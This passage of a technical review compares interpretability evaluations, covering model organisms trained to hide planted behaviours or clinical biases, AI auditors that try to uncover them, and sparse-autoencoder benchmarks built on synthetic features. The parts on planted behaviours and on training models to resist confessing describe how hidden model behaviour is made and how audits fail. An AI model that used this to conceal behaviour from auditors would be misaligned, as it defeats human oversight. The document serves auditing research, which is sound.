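- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it writes, here the average difference between the organism and the model it came from, so that an investigator can look for the behaviour in the altered text.
- The logit lens converts activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for words, as if they came from the final layer.
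- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

In the main tests, all four methods used the difference between the organism's activations and those of the model before it learned the behaviour.

### How far the scores vary

Szablewski and colleagues score the logit lens by the average probability it gives to words that an AI judge considers relevant to the behaviour. Their published scores for the OLMo organisms, taking the best of three layers, are:

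| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.0020 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.0003 | 0.019 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.0007 | 0.0088 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.687 |
| Documents, mixed | 0.021 | 0.0012 | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 0.024 | 0.0004 | left out |

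Many of the smallest values are below the noise floor, which the researchers estimated by having the judge for one behaviour score organisms with a different behaviour. But the large differences are hard to attribute to noise. Among the submarine organisms, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the organism with the lowest score mentioned submarines most often. The document-trained cake organisms gave false facts slightly less often than the rest, yet their scores are at least ten times higher. So differences in the strength of the behaviour can't explain the spread in scores.

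The training method that makes an organism easiest to read with the logit lens also depends on the behaviour. Document training gives the highest score for cakes, integrated DPO for Italian food, and unmixed transcripts for submarines. A researcher who tested only one behaviour could therefore be wrong about which method makes organisms easiest to read.

Chance variation in training doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers retrained the OLMo cake organisms with the data in two other orders, the scores of nearly all of them barely changed. This check is limited, because most methods score near zero on the cake behaviour, which leaves little room for variation.

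### Whether the methods agree about which organisms are easy

Distillation comes closest to affecting all methods equally. The activation oracle's accuracy averaged 41.1% on the directly trained organisms and 16.3% on the models distilled from them, and it fell for every behaviour and both architectures. Steering and the two lenses declined similarly on the distilled models that Szablewski and colleagues tested with them. But the size of the decline varied across organisms. The oracle's accuracy on distilled models averaged 28.9% when the teacher had been trained on transcripts and 5.6% when it had been trained with DPO.

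Integrated DPO is harder to reconcile with Tan's premise. Its organisms were essentially the hardest or second hardest for the activation oracle and for steering, for every behaviour and both base models. But among the seven Italian-food variants, integrated DPO had the highest logit lens score. If the methods shared one scale of difficulty, the same organism couldn't be among the hardest for two methods and the easiest for a third.

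That example is weaker evidence than it appears, because the winning score of 0.024 comes from layer 7, where the paper's appendix describes the logit-lens scores for Italian food as at or below the noise floor. At layer 14, integrated DPO comes second, with a much lower score. Still, the researchers found more broadly that the ranking of training methods isn't consistent across interpretability methods.

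The interaction between method and organism is clearer when the same method runs with and without the original model for comparison, because both versions are scored on the same scale. Without the original model, the activation oracle was about equally accurate on every Italian-food variant, but with it, accuracy varied greatly. The benefit of having the original model therefore depends on how the organism was trained.

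### Whether the methods change places

The Lottery study can't fully show whether a model organism affects all methods equally because it scores the methods in different units: accuracy for the oracle, a rating from 1 to 5 for steering, and a probability for the lenses. Only the two lenses share a scale, and they are identical at the last layer by construction.

In one case, the published logit-lens scores rank two methods differently depending on the organism variant. For the submarine organisms at layer 7, applying the lens to the organism alone scores higher than applying it to the activation difference for the three DPO variants, but lower for the two transcript variants. However, all ten scores are below 0.001, and those for the organism alone are at or below the noise floor. Above the noise floor, applying the lens to the difference scored higher.

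The best layer for steering can also depend on the behaviour. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at later ones for Italian food, but the reverse was true for submarines. If we count steering at layer 7 and steering at layer 14 as two methods, their ranking depends on the organism. Researchers building a benchmark have to fix a layer before comparing methods, and a layer chosen on one organism may disadvantage a method on another.

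Wang and colleagues provide a better test by scoring several approaches on one scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to each show one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 organisms that had reliably learned a bias. The auditor could always question the organism and read its reasoning, and in some runs it also had one interpretability tool. A judge rated the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

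All three tools (honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and a sparse autoencoder) helped with the race bias. But with the age bias, honesty steering, which pushes a model's activations towards those of an honest persona, lowered the average rating by 0.21. So the auditor with steering ranks above the auditor without it on one set of organisms and below it on another.

One age-bias organism shows how this can happen. Without a tool, the auditor scored 3.11 on average and noticed a preference for the most aggressive treatment. When the auditor used steering, the organism's reply to a case about valproic acid mentioned lithium instead. The auditor suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, never tested age, and scored 1.00 in every run.

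The race, gender and age organisms differ in their behaviour, so this reversal doesn't show what would happen if researchers planted the same bias in a different way. The auditor also had to spend two turns on each tool request, though it rarely came close to its 15-turn limit. But Tan's premise also covers organisms that differ in behaviour, and a benchmark with only one of the three biases could have ranked either auditor first, depending on the bias.

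### What an organism's general health predicts

Wang and colleagues suspected that some of the variation comes from side effects of training. A model that has learned to talk about cakes may also have become worse at everything else. They therefore check an organism in several ways besides how often it shows the behaviour:

- General knowledge, using a multiple-choice test called MMLU, with a further test of medical knowledge for the clinical organisms.
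- Chat quality, using an AI judge's ratings on a set of questions called MT-Bench.
- Natural reasoning, measured by whether another model can tell the organism's solutions to maths problems from the original model's. An accuracy of 50% is ideal because it means guessing.
- Natural activations, measured by decoding the average activation difference on unrelated web text into words and counting those that reveal the behaviour.

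They first applied these checks to Pando, a published set of organisms that recommend for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule. They retrained 80 of these organisms by DPO with the same rules and compared nine methods for recovering the rule. They scored each method by how well the rule it recovered predicts the organism's decisions.

This comparison shows both a shift common to all nine methods and an interaction, meaning an effect that differs between methods. The common shift comes from differences between the rules. Some rules depend almost entirely on one property, such as the car's condition, while others combine several. All nine methods scored higher on rules that a single property could imitate more closely, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.78. This includes a method that simply looked up the most similar car and never examined the network.

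Retraining removes this source of difficulty because it leaves the rule unchanged. Improvements in the four health measures explained an extra 25% of the variation in the logit lens's gains, but only 1 to 9% for six of the other methods. Better chat quality was associated with larger gains for the logit lens and smaller gains for relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer. The confidence intervals for those two effects don't overlap, although the overall result for relevance patching wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. Making an organism healthier therefore seems to help some methods more than others.

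Wang and colleagues' re-analysis of 19 organisms from the Lottery study is less convincing. Organisms with more general knowledge scored higher on the logit lens applied to the organism alone (correlation 0.76), as did those with better chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). None of the health measures reliably predicted the results of the activation oracle or of the logit lens applied to the activation difference. But in Szablewski and colleagues' data, the logit-lens scores for the organism alone stayed below 0.001 for all the main variants, so these correlations may only describe variation among scores too small to help anyone find the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also attribute most of the pattern to DPO, which did better than the other training methods on both the health measures and the lens.

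In the clinical organisms, even the direction of the relationship between an organism's health and how much the Jacobian lens reveals depends on the bias. Better medical knowledge correlated with more revealing lens output for the race bias (0.49), while better chat quality correlated with less revealing output for the gender and age biases (−0.40 and −0.49). Health was more weakly related to the auditor's success. Of 60 correlations between a health measure and the auditor's rating, only one remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

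A simpler measure, how often an organism mentioned the attribute it was biased on in the reasoning behind its biased answers, did much better. Across organisms, it had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of the auditor that had no interpretability tool. The rate was 79% for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age, which seems to be largely why the race bias was easiest to find.

### Whether better organisms can repair the benchmark

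One could argue that these problems are specific to crude model organisms. If researchers trained the organisms more realistically, the differences between methods might reflect the methods alone.

One proposal is to mix unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues found that simply amplifying the activation difference was often enough to expose a planted behaviour, and that mixing made detection harder. Szablewski and colleagues describe that effect as reliable even with one part unrelated data to ten parts relevant data, but their own results with equal parts were inconsistent. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo organisms, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four.

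Wang and colleagues also found that the effect of mixing on activations varied. For the Italian-food organisms trained by DPO, mixing reduced the share of revealing words in the decoded difference from 5.5% to zero. For the document-trained cake organisms, the share was 22.5% without mixing and 25.2% with it. Mixing also made the clinical organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Organisms trained with one chat collection picked up its frequent use of bullet points, which appeared in 11.1% of their maths solutions and 1.5% of the original model's.

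They recommend DPO without extra chat data, followed by merging, which takes a weighted average of the organism's weights and the original model's:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

A smaller *q* gives a healthier model with a weaker behaviour. In one age-bias organism, the bias stayed about as strong when *q* was lowered to 0.8, but eventually became too weak to count at lower values. Merged organisms had the best combined health score for all three biases, but only 58 of 315 had a strong and selective enough bias to pass, compared with 34 of 72 trained by DPO alone.

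These techniques produce models closer to the original, but work on them hasn't shown that methods keep the same order on such models, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Integrated DPO was meant to be realistic, and its organisms also look healthy on Wang and colleagues' measures, but they are unusually hard for the activation oracle and steering. In the re-analysis of the Lottery organisms, by contrast, healthier organisms were easier to read with the logit lens. If both findings hold, making an organism more realistic changes how the methods compare. Doing so may well be worthwhile, since people want a ranking on realistic models, but the choice of organism would still affect the comparison.

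A harder organism is not always a better test either, because when a method scores close to noise, a benchmark is unlikely to distinguish it from a worse one. Szablewski and colleagues recommend distilling from DPO-trained teachers as a way to make difficult organisms with few resources. The activation oracle's average accuracy on these organisms was 5.6%, and its estimated noise floor at one of the two layers was between 2.7% and 6.4%, depending on the behaviours compared.

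Szablewski and colleagues' other recommendation is stronger. They suggest testing every method on organisms with varied behaviours and training methods, matched in how often they show the behaviour. If one method does best on nearly all of them, the reason is probably not an accident of training. The advantage of using the original model for comparison seems to be such a result, since it appeared wherever scores were above the noise floor.

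A varied suite of organisms can't produce a single ranking of methods when the order depends on the organism. In the clinical study, the auditor with steering would do better on a suite made up mostly of race-bias organisms, and the auditor without steering would do better on one made up mostly of age-bias organisms. An average over both kinds would depend on how many of each the designers included, so reporting the results separately would be more informative.

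Sheshadri and colleagues used several training techniques to build the models in AuditBench. They found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and that better adversarial training against confessing made auditing harder still. A lower overall success rate could mean that all methods did worse by a similar amount, or that some were affected more than others. Szablewski and colleagues also note that the benchmark doesn't match how strongly its models show each behaviour, which may explain some of the difference. In their own logit-lens scores for cakes, the behaviour was easier to read after training on documents than after training on transcripts, but the difference wasn't clear for Italian food.

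Tan's argument may be stronger for comparisons between two sparse autoencoder designs. Steering, an activation oracle and a logit lens work in very different ways, so it isn't surprising that they have trouble with different organisms. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations have more in common, and their scores might rise and fall together. These experiments provide little evidence either way. Szablewski and colleagues tried one pre-trained autoencoder on twelve Gemma organisms, and with prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one organism scored above the noise floor (0.062 against 0.057).

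## Models whose features are fixed by construction

Researchers who train a model organism have to work out afterwards which features it represents. They could avoid this by choosing the features and building them in. M would then equal T, so any listed feature missing from R would be the method's failure. Researchers have tried several such designs, and those with the firmest guarantees tend to be the least like a language model.

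### Toy models of superposition

In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter generates a list *x* of sparse feature values. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx* and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The experimenter knows T because they generated the features. Training still determines M, but the experimenter can read M from the weights. Column *i* of *W* is the direction for feature *i*, and if that column is close to zero, the network does not represent the feature.

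Such a network only copies its input through a bottleneck, so it computes nothing that resembles language modelling. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, the 2024 report behind Tan's doubts about these networks, describes an attempt to test sparse autoencoders on them. The team counted the attempt as a negative result even though the autoencoders usually recovered the true directions perfectly.

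Recovery was too easy. When the researchers varied the autoencoder's width and sparsity penalty, the results changed abruptly at the true number of features, and they had never seen such a clean change in a language model. Autoencoders for language models also tend to need special techniques to revive columns that have stopped firing, but the toy ones mostly didn't. A benchmark on which nearly every method scores close to 100% can't show which method is better. Recovery became harder when there were many more features than dimensions, but the researchers were unsure how meaningful that was.

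### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, the compiler that Tan considered, builds a network without training. Researchers write a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own dimension of the activations, which guarantees what the network represents and where.

The resulting networks look very unnatural because most of their weights and activations are zero and they contain no superposition. The Tracr paper tries to add superposition by learning a matrix that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. Every layer reads and writes through this same matrix.

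Google DeepMind tried this too and gave up, mainly because compression reintroduces training, which can change the algorithm. If the reading and writing matrices can differ, the pair acts as an extra trainable layer that can learn a different computation. Even a single shared matrix often stretched one direction far more than the others in programs that choose between categories. The original algorithm didn't seem to need this stretching, and the team thought it lowered the loss by making the output more confident.

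One standard example is a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are of a certain kind. Tracr compiles it into a network with 14 dimensions, and compressed versions with seven or more dimensions have a fairly low loss. Unlike the program, these versions make some mistakes, so they can't be carrying out exactly the same algorithm. If an interpretability method fails to find one of the program's variables in a compressed network, the method may have missed it or the variable may no longer be there, an ambiguity Tracr was supposed to remove.

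The team also doubted that superposition belongs in these networks. Overlapping directions cause little interference when the features rarely occur together. A language model can store features for chess and for baking in overlapping directions because few texts are about both. A Tracr network runs the same program on every input and uses all its variables each time, so overlap would cause constant interference. Tan wants an organism that performs many tasks, and this is a good reason to want one.

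### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, keep the known program but put it into a more natural network. They train a new transformer to perform the same steps as a compiled Tracr network. For each working component of the compiled network, they choose a counterpart in the new one and train it to do the same job. These counterparts form the circuit, the parts of the network that carry out the task. The new network's remaining components should do nothing.

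The training relies on swaps. The researchers run a network on an input *b*, but give one component the activation it would have had on another input *s*. If the two networks perform the same computation, the same swap should have the same effect on both. With *H* for the compiled network, *L* for the new one, *V* for a component of *H* and Π(*V*) for its counterpart, the training penalises

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{Swap}(H,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{Swap}(L,b,s,\Pi(V))\big).$$

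This existing technique never swaps the spare components, so they can end up doing some of the work. Suppose the program computes 3*x* + 2 and the new network adds up the outputs of three components. The one in the circuit outputs 3*x* + 2, while the two spare ones output *x* and −*x*. The spare outputs cancel, so the network is always right and passes every swap in the formula, although two components outside the circuit are active and affect the total. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, in which *U* is a spare component and $y_b$ is the correct output for *b*:

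$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{Swap}(L,b,s,U)\big)$$

Swapping either spare component in the example would now change the answer and incur a penalty.

This guarantee comes from tests rather than from a compiler, as Tracr's does. The researchers trained their 16 main networks until they passed 100% of both kinds of swap on held-out inputs. In further tests, replacing a component's activation with its average had an effect only if the component was in the circuit, but replacing it with zero sometimes had an effect for spare components too. The researchers concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The second penalty also allows a spare component to add the same constant to every output, which zeroing would remove but a swap would not.

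The networks are much more natural than Tracr's. Their weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, and ACDC, a circuit-finding method, affects them more as it affects such a network. But the training also seems to have given them unusually small gradients (a gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change inside the network). On these networks ACDC, which intervenes on connections, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. An earlier comparison on other networks had found little difference between the two methods. Some of ACDC's lead may therefore come from how the organisms were made, as happened with planted behaviours. Small gradients don't undermine every gradient-based method, though, because one that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

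Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in these networks won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. This is usually a fair inference, because the networks are tiny and each performs a single task. The inference would be wrong for a method that failed only because of the small gradients.

The benchmark is little help in evaluating sparse autoencoders. Its answer key specifies which component carries each variable but not the direction that encodes it within the component. The researchers didn't test autoencoders because a network that performs one small task has too few features to need superposition. They suggest training networks that contain several circuits and using an answer key that goes into finer detail than whole components.

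### A toy model that solved a different problem

Another approach is to design a task that seems to require superposition and train a network on it. In 2025 Braun and colleagues built a toy model of "compressed computation", in which 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions. Each function was the ReLU of one input, and few inputs were active at a time. A network could compute 50 of the functions exactly, with one neuron each, and output zero for the rest. For active inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, this network's average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06, so it appeared to compute more than 50 functions with its 50 neurons.

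*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces the improvement to a flaw in the set-up. The model stored its inputs as random directions that weren't quite perpendicular, and a bypass connection carried the inputs directly to the output. A little of each input therefore leaked into the outputs for the others, and the neurons could lower the error by correcting the leak. Their real target was

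$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_j E_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where the numbers $E_{ij}$ describe the leak. When the researchers removed the leak, the network did no better than the simple solution. Up to a point, a larger leak gave a larger advantage. They also trained a network with the leak and then continued its training without it, in case the leak had merely helped the network learn. The error immediately rose to the simple solution's level or higher.

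The designers had fixed the task, but training determined how the network solved it. If someone had assumed that this network computed 100 functions in superposition and tested interpretability methods against that assumption, a method that found something else might have been correct. Researchers have since removed the bypass and trained the network on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. That version does seem to share its neurons among all 100 functions.

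### Activations with no network behind them

The surest way to know which features a set of activations contains is to make the activations directly. The experimenter chooses a direction $d_i$ for each feature, decides at random which features are present, gives each of those a strength $c_i$, and adds them up:

$$a=\sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

No network has to learn the features, so M equals T by definition. But no network uses the vectors either, so researchers can't edit a feature and watch behaviour change. This makes the data unsuitable for any method that depends on what a network does with its features.

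Conjecture's early experiment used random directions as features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and their occurrences were correlated. Autoencoders with one to eight columns per feature recovered almost all the features. The researchers also looked for signs of success that they could check without knowing the true features. One was whether separately trained autoencoders agree, which they reasoned would be unlikely if the dictionaries were wrong, since there are many possible wrong dictionaries. The results on a small language model looked different enough that they couldn't say whether the autoencoders had found its true features. They planned to alter the artificial data until it gave results similar to the language model's.

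### Nine per cent of the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* made the artificial problem much harder by using 32 features per dimension instead of two. Each vector combined about 20 of the 3,200 features, chosen independently, and the autoencoders matched these numbers in size and sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its direction.

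When some features were much more common than others, the BatchTopK autoencoder, a widely used design, recovered 297 of the 3,200 features (9%) but explained 71% of the variance. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder that finds only those captures most of what there is to reconstruct.

That explanation doesn't work when all the features are equally common. In that case, the same design recovered three of the 3,200 features and still explained 67% of the variance. With 3,200 columns in a space of only 100 dimensions, there are many ways to approximate a vector using 20 of them, and the training objective doesn't require the true ones.

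If an autoencoder recovered 9% of a list of chess features from ChessGPT, the network might not represent the other 91%, or might represent them in other terms. The artificial data rule out both possibilities, because the experimenter added every feature on the list as a direction.

Recovering a dictionary from sparse sums is hard in general, and under weak conditions more than one dictionary may fit the data, so a method may miss features that no method could recover. When the features were equally common, however, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. The case against the methods is weaker when frequencies are unequal, because the rarest features hardly ever appear and even TopK missed more than half of the features.

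### A larger and more structured test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench partly because artificial data sets tend to be small and different in every paper. Theirs has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, and it includes several kinds of structure that researchers expect in language models:

- Some features are far more common than others. The most common have a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
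- Features are correlated. The generator draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's frequency.
- 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent are never active together.

The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 columns, a quarter of the number of features. Recall against the whole list would be misleading, because even a perfect autoencoder of this size could give only a quarter of the features their own column. The benchmark instead compares each column with the true feature closest to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small size because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer columns than the model has features, and because a narrow autoencoder tends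 to blend several features into one column. They regard that blending as a fault that better designs should overcome.

The best design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages cover slightly different sets of features, but the probes show that the common features are easy to read from these activations, so interference can't explain the whole gap. A lack of examples can't explain it either, since even the rarest features should occur around 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

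Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used controlled data to trace matching pursuit's good reconstruction to the overlap between directions. They fixed the number of features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap more. The other designs then explained less of the variance, while matching pursuit explained more, even though its columns matched the true features less well. On a language model, researchers would have seen only the good reconstruction, and they couldn't have adjusted the overlap to find the cause.

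| | Conjecture | *Sanity Checks* | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 2 | 32 | 21 |
| How features occur | Correlated | Independently | Correlated, partly in trees |
| Autoencoder columns per feature | 1 to 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Result | Nearly all recovered | 7 to 43% recovered with unequal frequencies | Best average F1 about 0.88 |

### How far the results carry over

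All these experiments support firm conclusions about how the method performs on the artificial data. To draw conclusions about language models, we must assume that the artificial activations resemble real ones in the ways that matter.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that their synthetic data resembles language-model activations. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns already seen in language models, including the contrast between Matryoshka and matching-pursuit autoencoders. As in language models, two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform almost identically, autoencoders detect features less well than supervised probes, and letting more columns fire raises recall but lowers precision. Conjecture had hoped to achieve roughly this kind of match by altering its data. The match is encouraging, but quite different data might produce the same patterns, and Chanin and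 Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, or how correlated or overlapping they should be.

They also argue, more cautiously, that the benchmark is a lower bound. Features in this data are directions, as autoencoders assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false. *Sanity Checks* similarly argues that more realistic data would only make its test harder.

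Both arguments require the artificial problem to be easier than the real one in every important respect, which isn't certain. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of a little over 0.35 with it. The average for this cosine in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is about what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. By that estimate, *Sanity Checks* tested its autoencoders under more than twice the overlap of a real model. By Google DeepMind's reasoning about chess and baking, trained networks may also arrange their directions so that features which occur together overlap less. Random directions aren't arranged this way, so a real network's features could be easier to separate in this respect.

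Rankings can also depend on details of the data. Matryoshka autoencoders usually matched the true directions best in SynthSAEBench. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more between occurrences, the oldest design, with the plain sparsity penalty, matched them best. We can't tell which ranking applies to a language model without knowing how much its feature strengths vary.

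TopK's success raises the same question. *Sanity Checks* concludes that TopK's lead is an artefact of the simplified data, because on real activations a fully trained TopK autoencoder was not much better than versions with parts frozen at random values. That evidence is weak, since the measures used on real activations don't show whether an autoencoder has recovered true features. *Sanity Checks* itself makes this point about the other designs. On Gemma 2 2B, frozen or nearly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Full training gave significantly better results in about two-thirds of the comparisons on the last two measures, but the differences were often small.

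Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend developing new designs on artificial data and then confirming them on language-model benchmarks. But if random components can score nearly as well on those benchmarks, a good score may not show that a design that found the true features in artificial data also finds them in language models.

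## What a benchmark score can claim

Researchers can use a result such as "the method recovered 45 of 100 listed features" to support several claims. Each claim requires an assumption that they can't derive from the score.

| Claim about the method | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| It finds these 45 features | The model represents all 45, and each match is to the feature itself, not to something correlated with it |
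| It finds a certain share of the listed features that the model represents | Researchers know roughly how many listed features the model represents |
| It misses features that are there | Independent evidence shows that the model represents the missed features |
| It finds everything the model represents | The method recovers the whole list, and the list contains every represented feature |
| It will do as well on a large language model | The organism resembles the language model in whatever ways affect the method |

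The claim about the 45 particular features needs the least. Whether the organism represents the other 55 makes no difference to it.

### Bounds on recall

Suppose the list has *n* features, the model represents *m* of them, and the method recovers *k*. If the model represents every listed feature that the method recovers, then *k* ≤ *m* ≤ *n*, and so

$$\frac{k}{n}\ \le\ \frac{k}{m}\ \le\ 1.$$

The score against the list, *k*/*n*, is therefore a lower bound on recall of the listed features that M represents. In the example, the method finds at least 45% of those features, and more than 45% if M lacks any features on the list.

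Knowing part of M narrows the range. Suppose probes and edits confirm that the model represents 60 of the listed features, rule out 20 and leave 20 in doubt. Then *m* lies between 60 and 80, and recall lies between 45/80 and 45/60, or 0.56 and 0.75.

Knowing which features the method recovered also helps. If ten of the 45 are among the doubtful 20, and we still assume that the model represents every feature the method recovers, then *m* is at least 70, so recall is at most 45/70, or 0.64. But that assumption uses the method under test as evidence about the model. Without it, those ten could be false matches while the model represents the other ten doubtful features, and recall could be as low as 35/70, or 0.50.

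All these bounds apply only to the listed part of M. If the model represents 60 listed features and 60 unlisted ones, and the method finds 45 of the listed ones and none of the unlisted ones, its recall over all the model's features is 45/120, or 0.38, which is lower than its score against the list.

### High scores and low scores

If M is unknown, a score of 0.95 means recall is between 0.95 and 1, while a score of 0.10 means it could be anywhere between 0.10 and 1. So Tan's conclusion that absolute error is unusable is right for low scores but too strong for high ones. A high score also shows that the organism represents nearly all the true features, because the model must represent the features that the method recovered.

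A high score supports a method only if the matches are genuine, so it needs controls such as an untrained network. Even then, it supports the method only on the features the method found. A method that recovers 95 features of the form "there is a knight on f3" may still be unable to find forks.

A low score counts against the method only if the model represents what the method missed. In the example, the method missed 55 listed features. The model lacks between 20 and 40 of these, so the method missed between 15 and 35 features that the model does represent. We can conclude this without knowing which features those are. If *m* could be as low as 45, the method might have found every listed feature that the model represents.

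Researchers need evidence that the model represents a particular feature before they can blame the method for missing it. Huben had such evidence from probes for the board squares in OthelloGPT.

### What a filter leaves out

Tan's filter is meant to remove only features the model lacks. If it also removes features the model represents, it favours methods that miss those same features.

Suppose the model represents 80 listed features, 60 as directions and 20 non-linearly, and researchers filter the list with linear probes. The filter removes all 20 non-linear features.

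| | Linear features found (of 60) | Non-linear features found (of 20) | Score after the filter | Recall against all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Non-linear method | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The filtered benchmark ranks the autoencoder first, although the other method finds more of what the model represents.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods trained with non-linear functions did substantially better in a competition to locate the variables a language model uses in a task. These methods may have found variables that linear methods can't, or their flexibility may have let them score well without finding variables the model uses.

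Tan mentions another possible filter, which keeps the features that transfer to a different model. It would favour features that many models share, and might reject a real feature that only the organism has. Whichever filter they use, researchers can publish the rejected features and the unfiltered score so readers can see how much the result depends on the filter.

### Comparing what the features can do

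Another remedy is to test whether the method's features can serve the same functions as features the model is known to represent, instead of matching features one by one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary".

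Earlier research had traced the parts of the network that do this and found that three attributes matter: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John) and which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each value of each attribute. For Mary as the indirect object (IO), it is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid \mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a].$$

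They then approximated each activation as the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. They called the full set of vectors a supervised feature dictionary. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Alice's.

They tested the dictionary in two main ways. In the reconstruction test, they replaced the real activations with the approximations and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the approximation, leaving only what it had failed to capture, and checked whether the preference disappeared. In the editing test, they changed one attribute and checked whether the model made the same prediction as it did with real activations from a prompt containing the new value.

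The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, which shows that the activations contain the three attributes in a form that simple edits can use. If an autoencoder fails the same tests, an incomplete organism can't be the reason.

An autoencoder might divide the information differently and still be useful, so Makelov and colleagues let it use whichever columns worked best. For each edit, a search removed one column and added another to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. But an autoencoder with about 100,000 columns could score well by having a separate column for every combination of names and order, as in Tan's X and Y example. A single swap would then replace everything, so the researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit removed.

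Autoencoders with the plain sparsity penalty passed the reconstruction test only when trained on prompts for this task rather than on general web text. Even then, they were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK autoencoders, were competitive with the supervised dictionary. A control autoencoder with its columns frozen at random values did much worse, so the trained columns had learned something useful.

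The TopK result is less general than it may appear. These autoencoders were also trained on the task's own prompts, and the researchers allowed them three active columns per activation, matching the number of attributes. Someone exploring an unfamiliar part of a model wouldn't know how many to allow.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed the attributes. They tried other sets and got no better results, and the tests give some protection because a badly chosen set should reconstruct the activations poorly. However, they also prove that if no linear method can detect an attribute, the dictionary's vectors for it shrink to zero with unlimited data, so the dictionary misses the same attributes that a linear probe would.

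### Supervised dictionaries in larger models

This approach requires knowing where the model handles each attribute, which is rarely known outside a few well-studied tasks. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates that step with attribution patching. It compares pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, finds the connections between attention heads (components that move information between words) with the largest estimated effect on the answer, and builds the supervised dictionary at those places.

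On the Mary and John task, the researchers' dictionary scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction tests, where 1 is ideal, and over 90% of its edits worked. On a second task, in which Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B had to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, the reconstruction scores stayed above 0.9 and more than 80% of the edits worked. Publicly available autoencoders did worse on all three models. For one group of connections in Gemma, changing 16 autoencoder features produced the right prediction in only 40 to 50% of cases.

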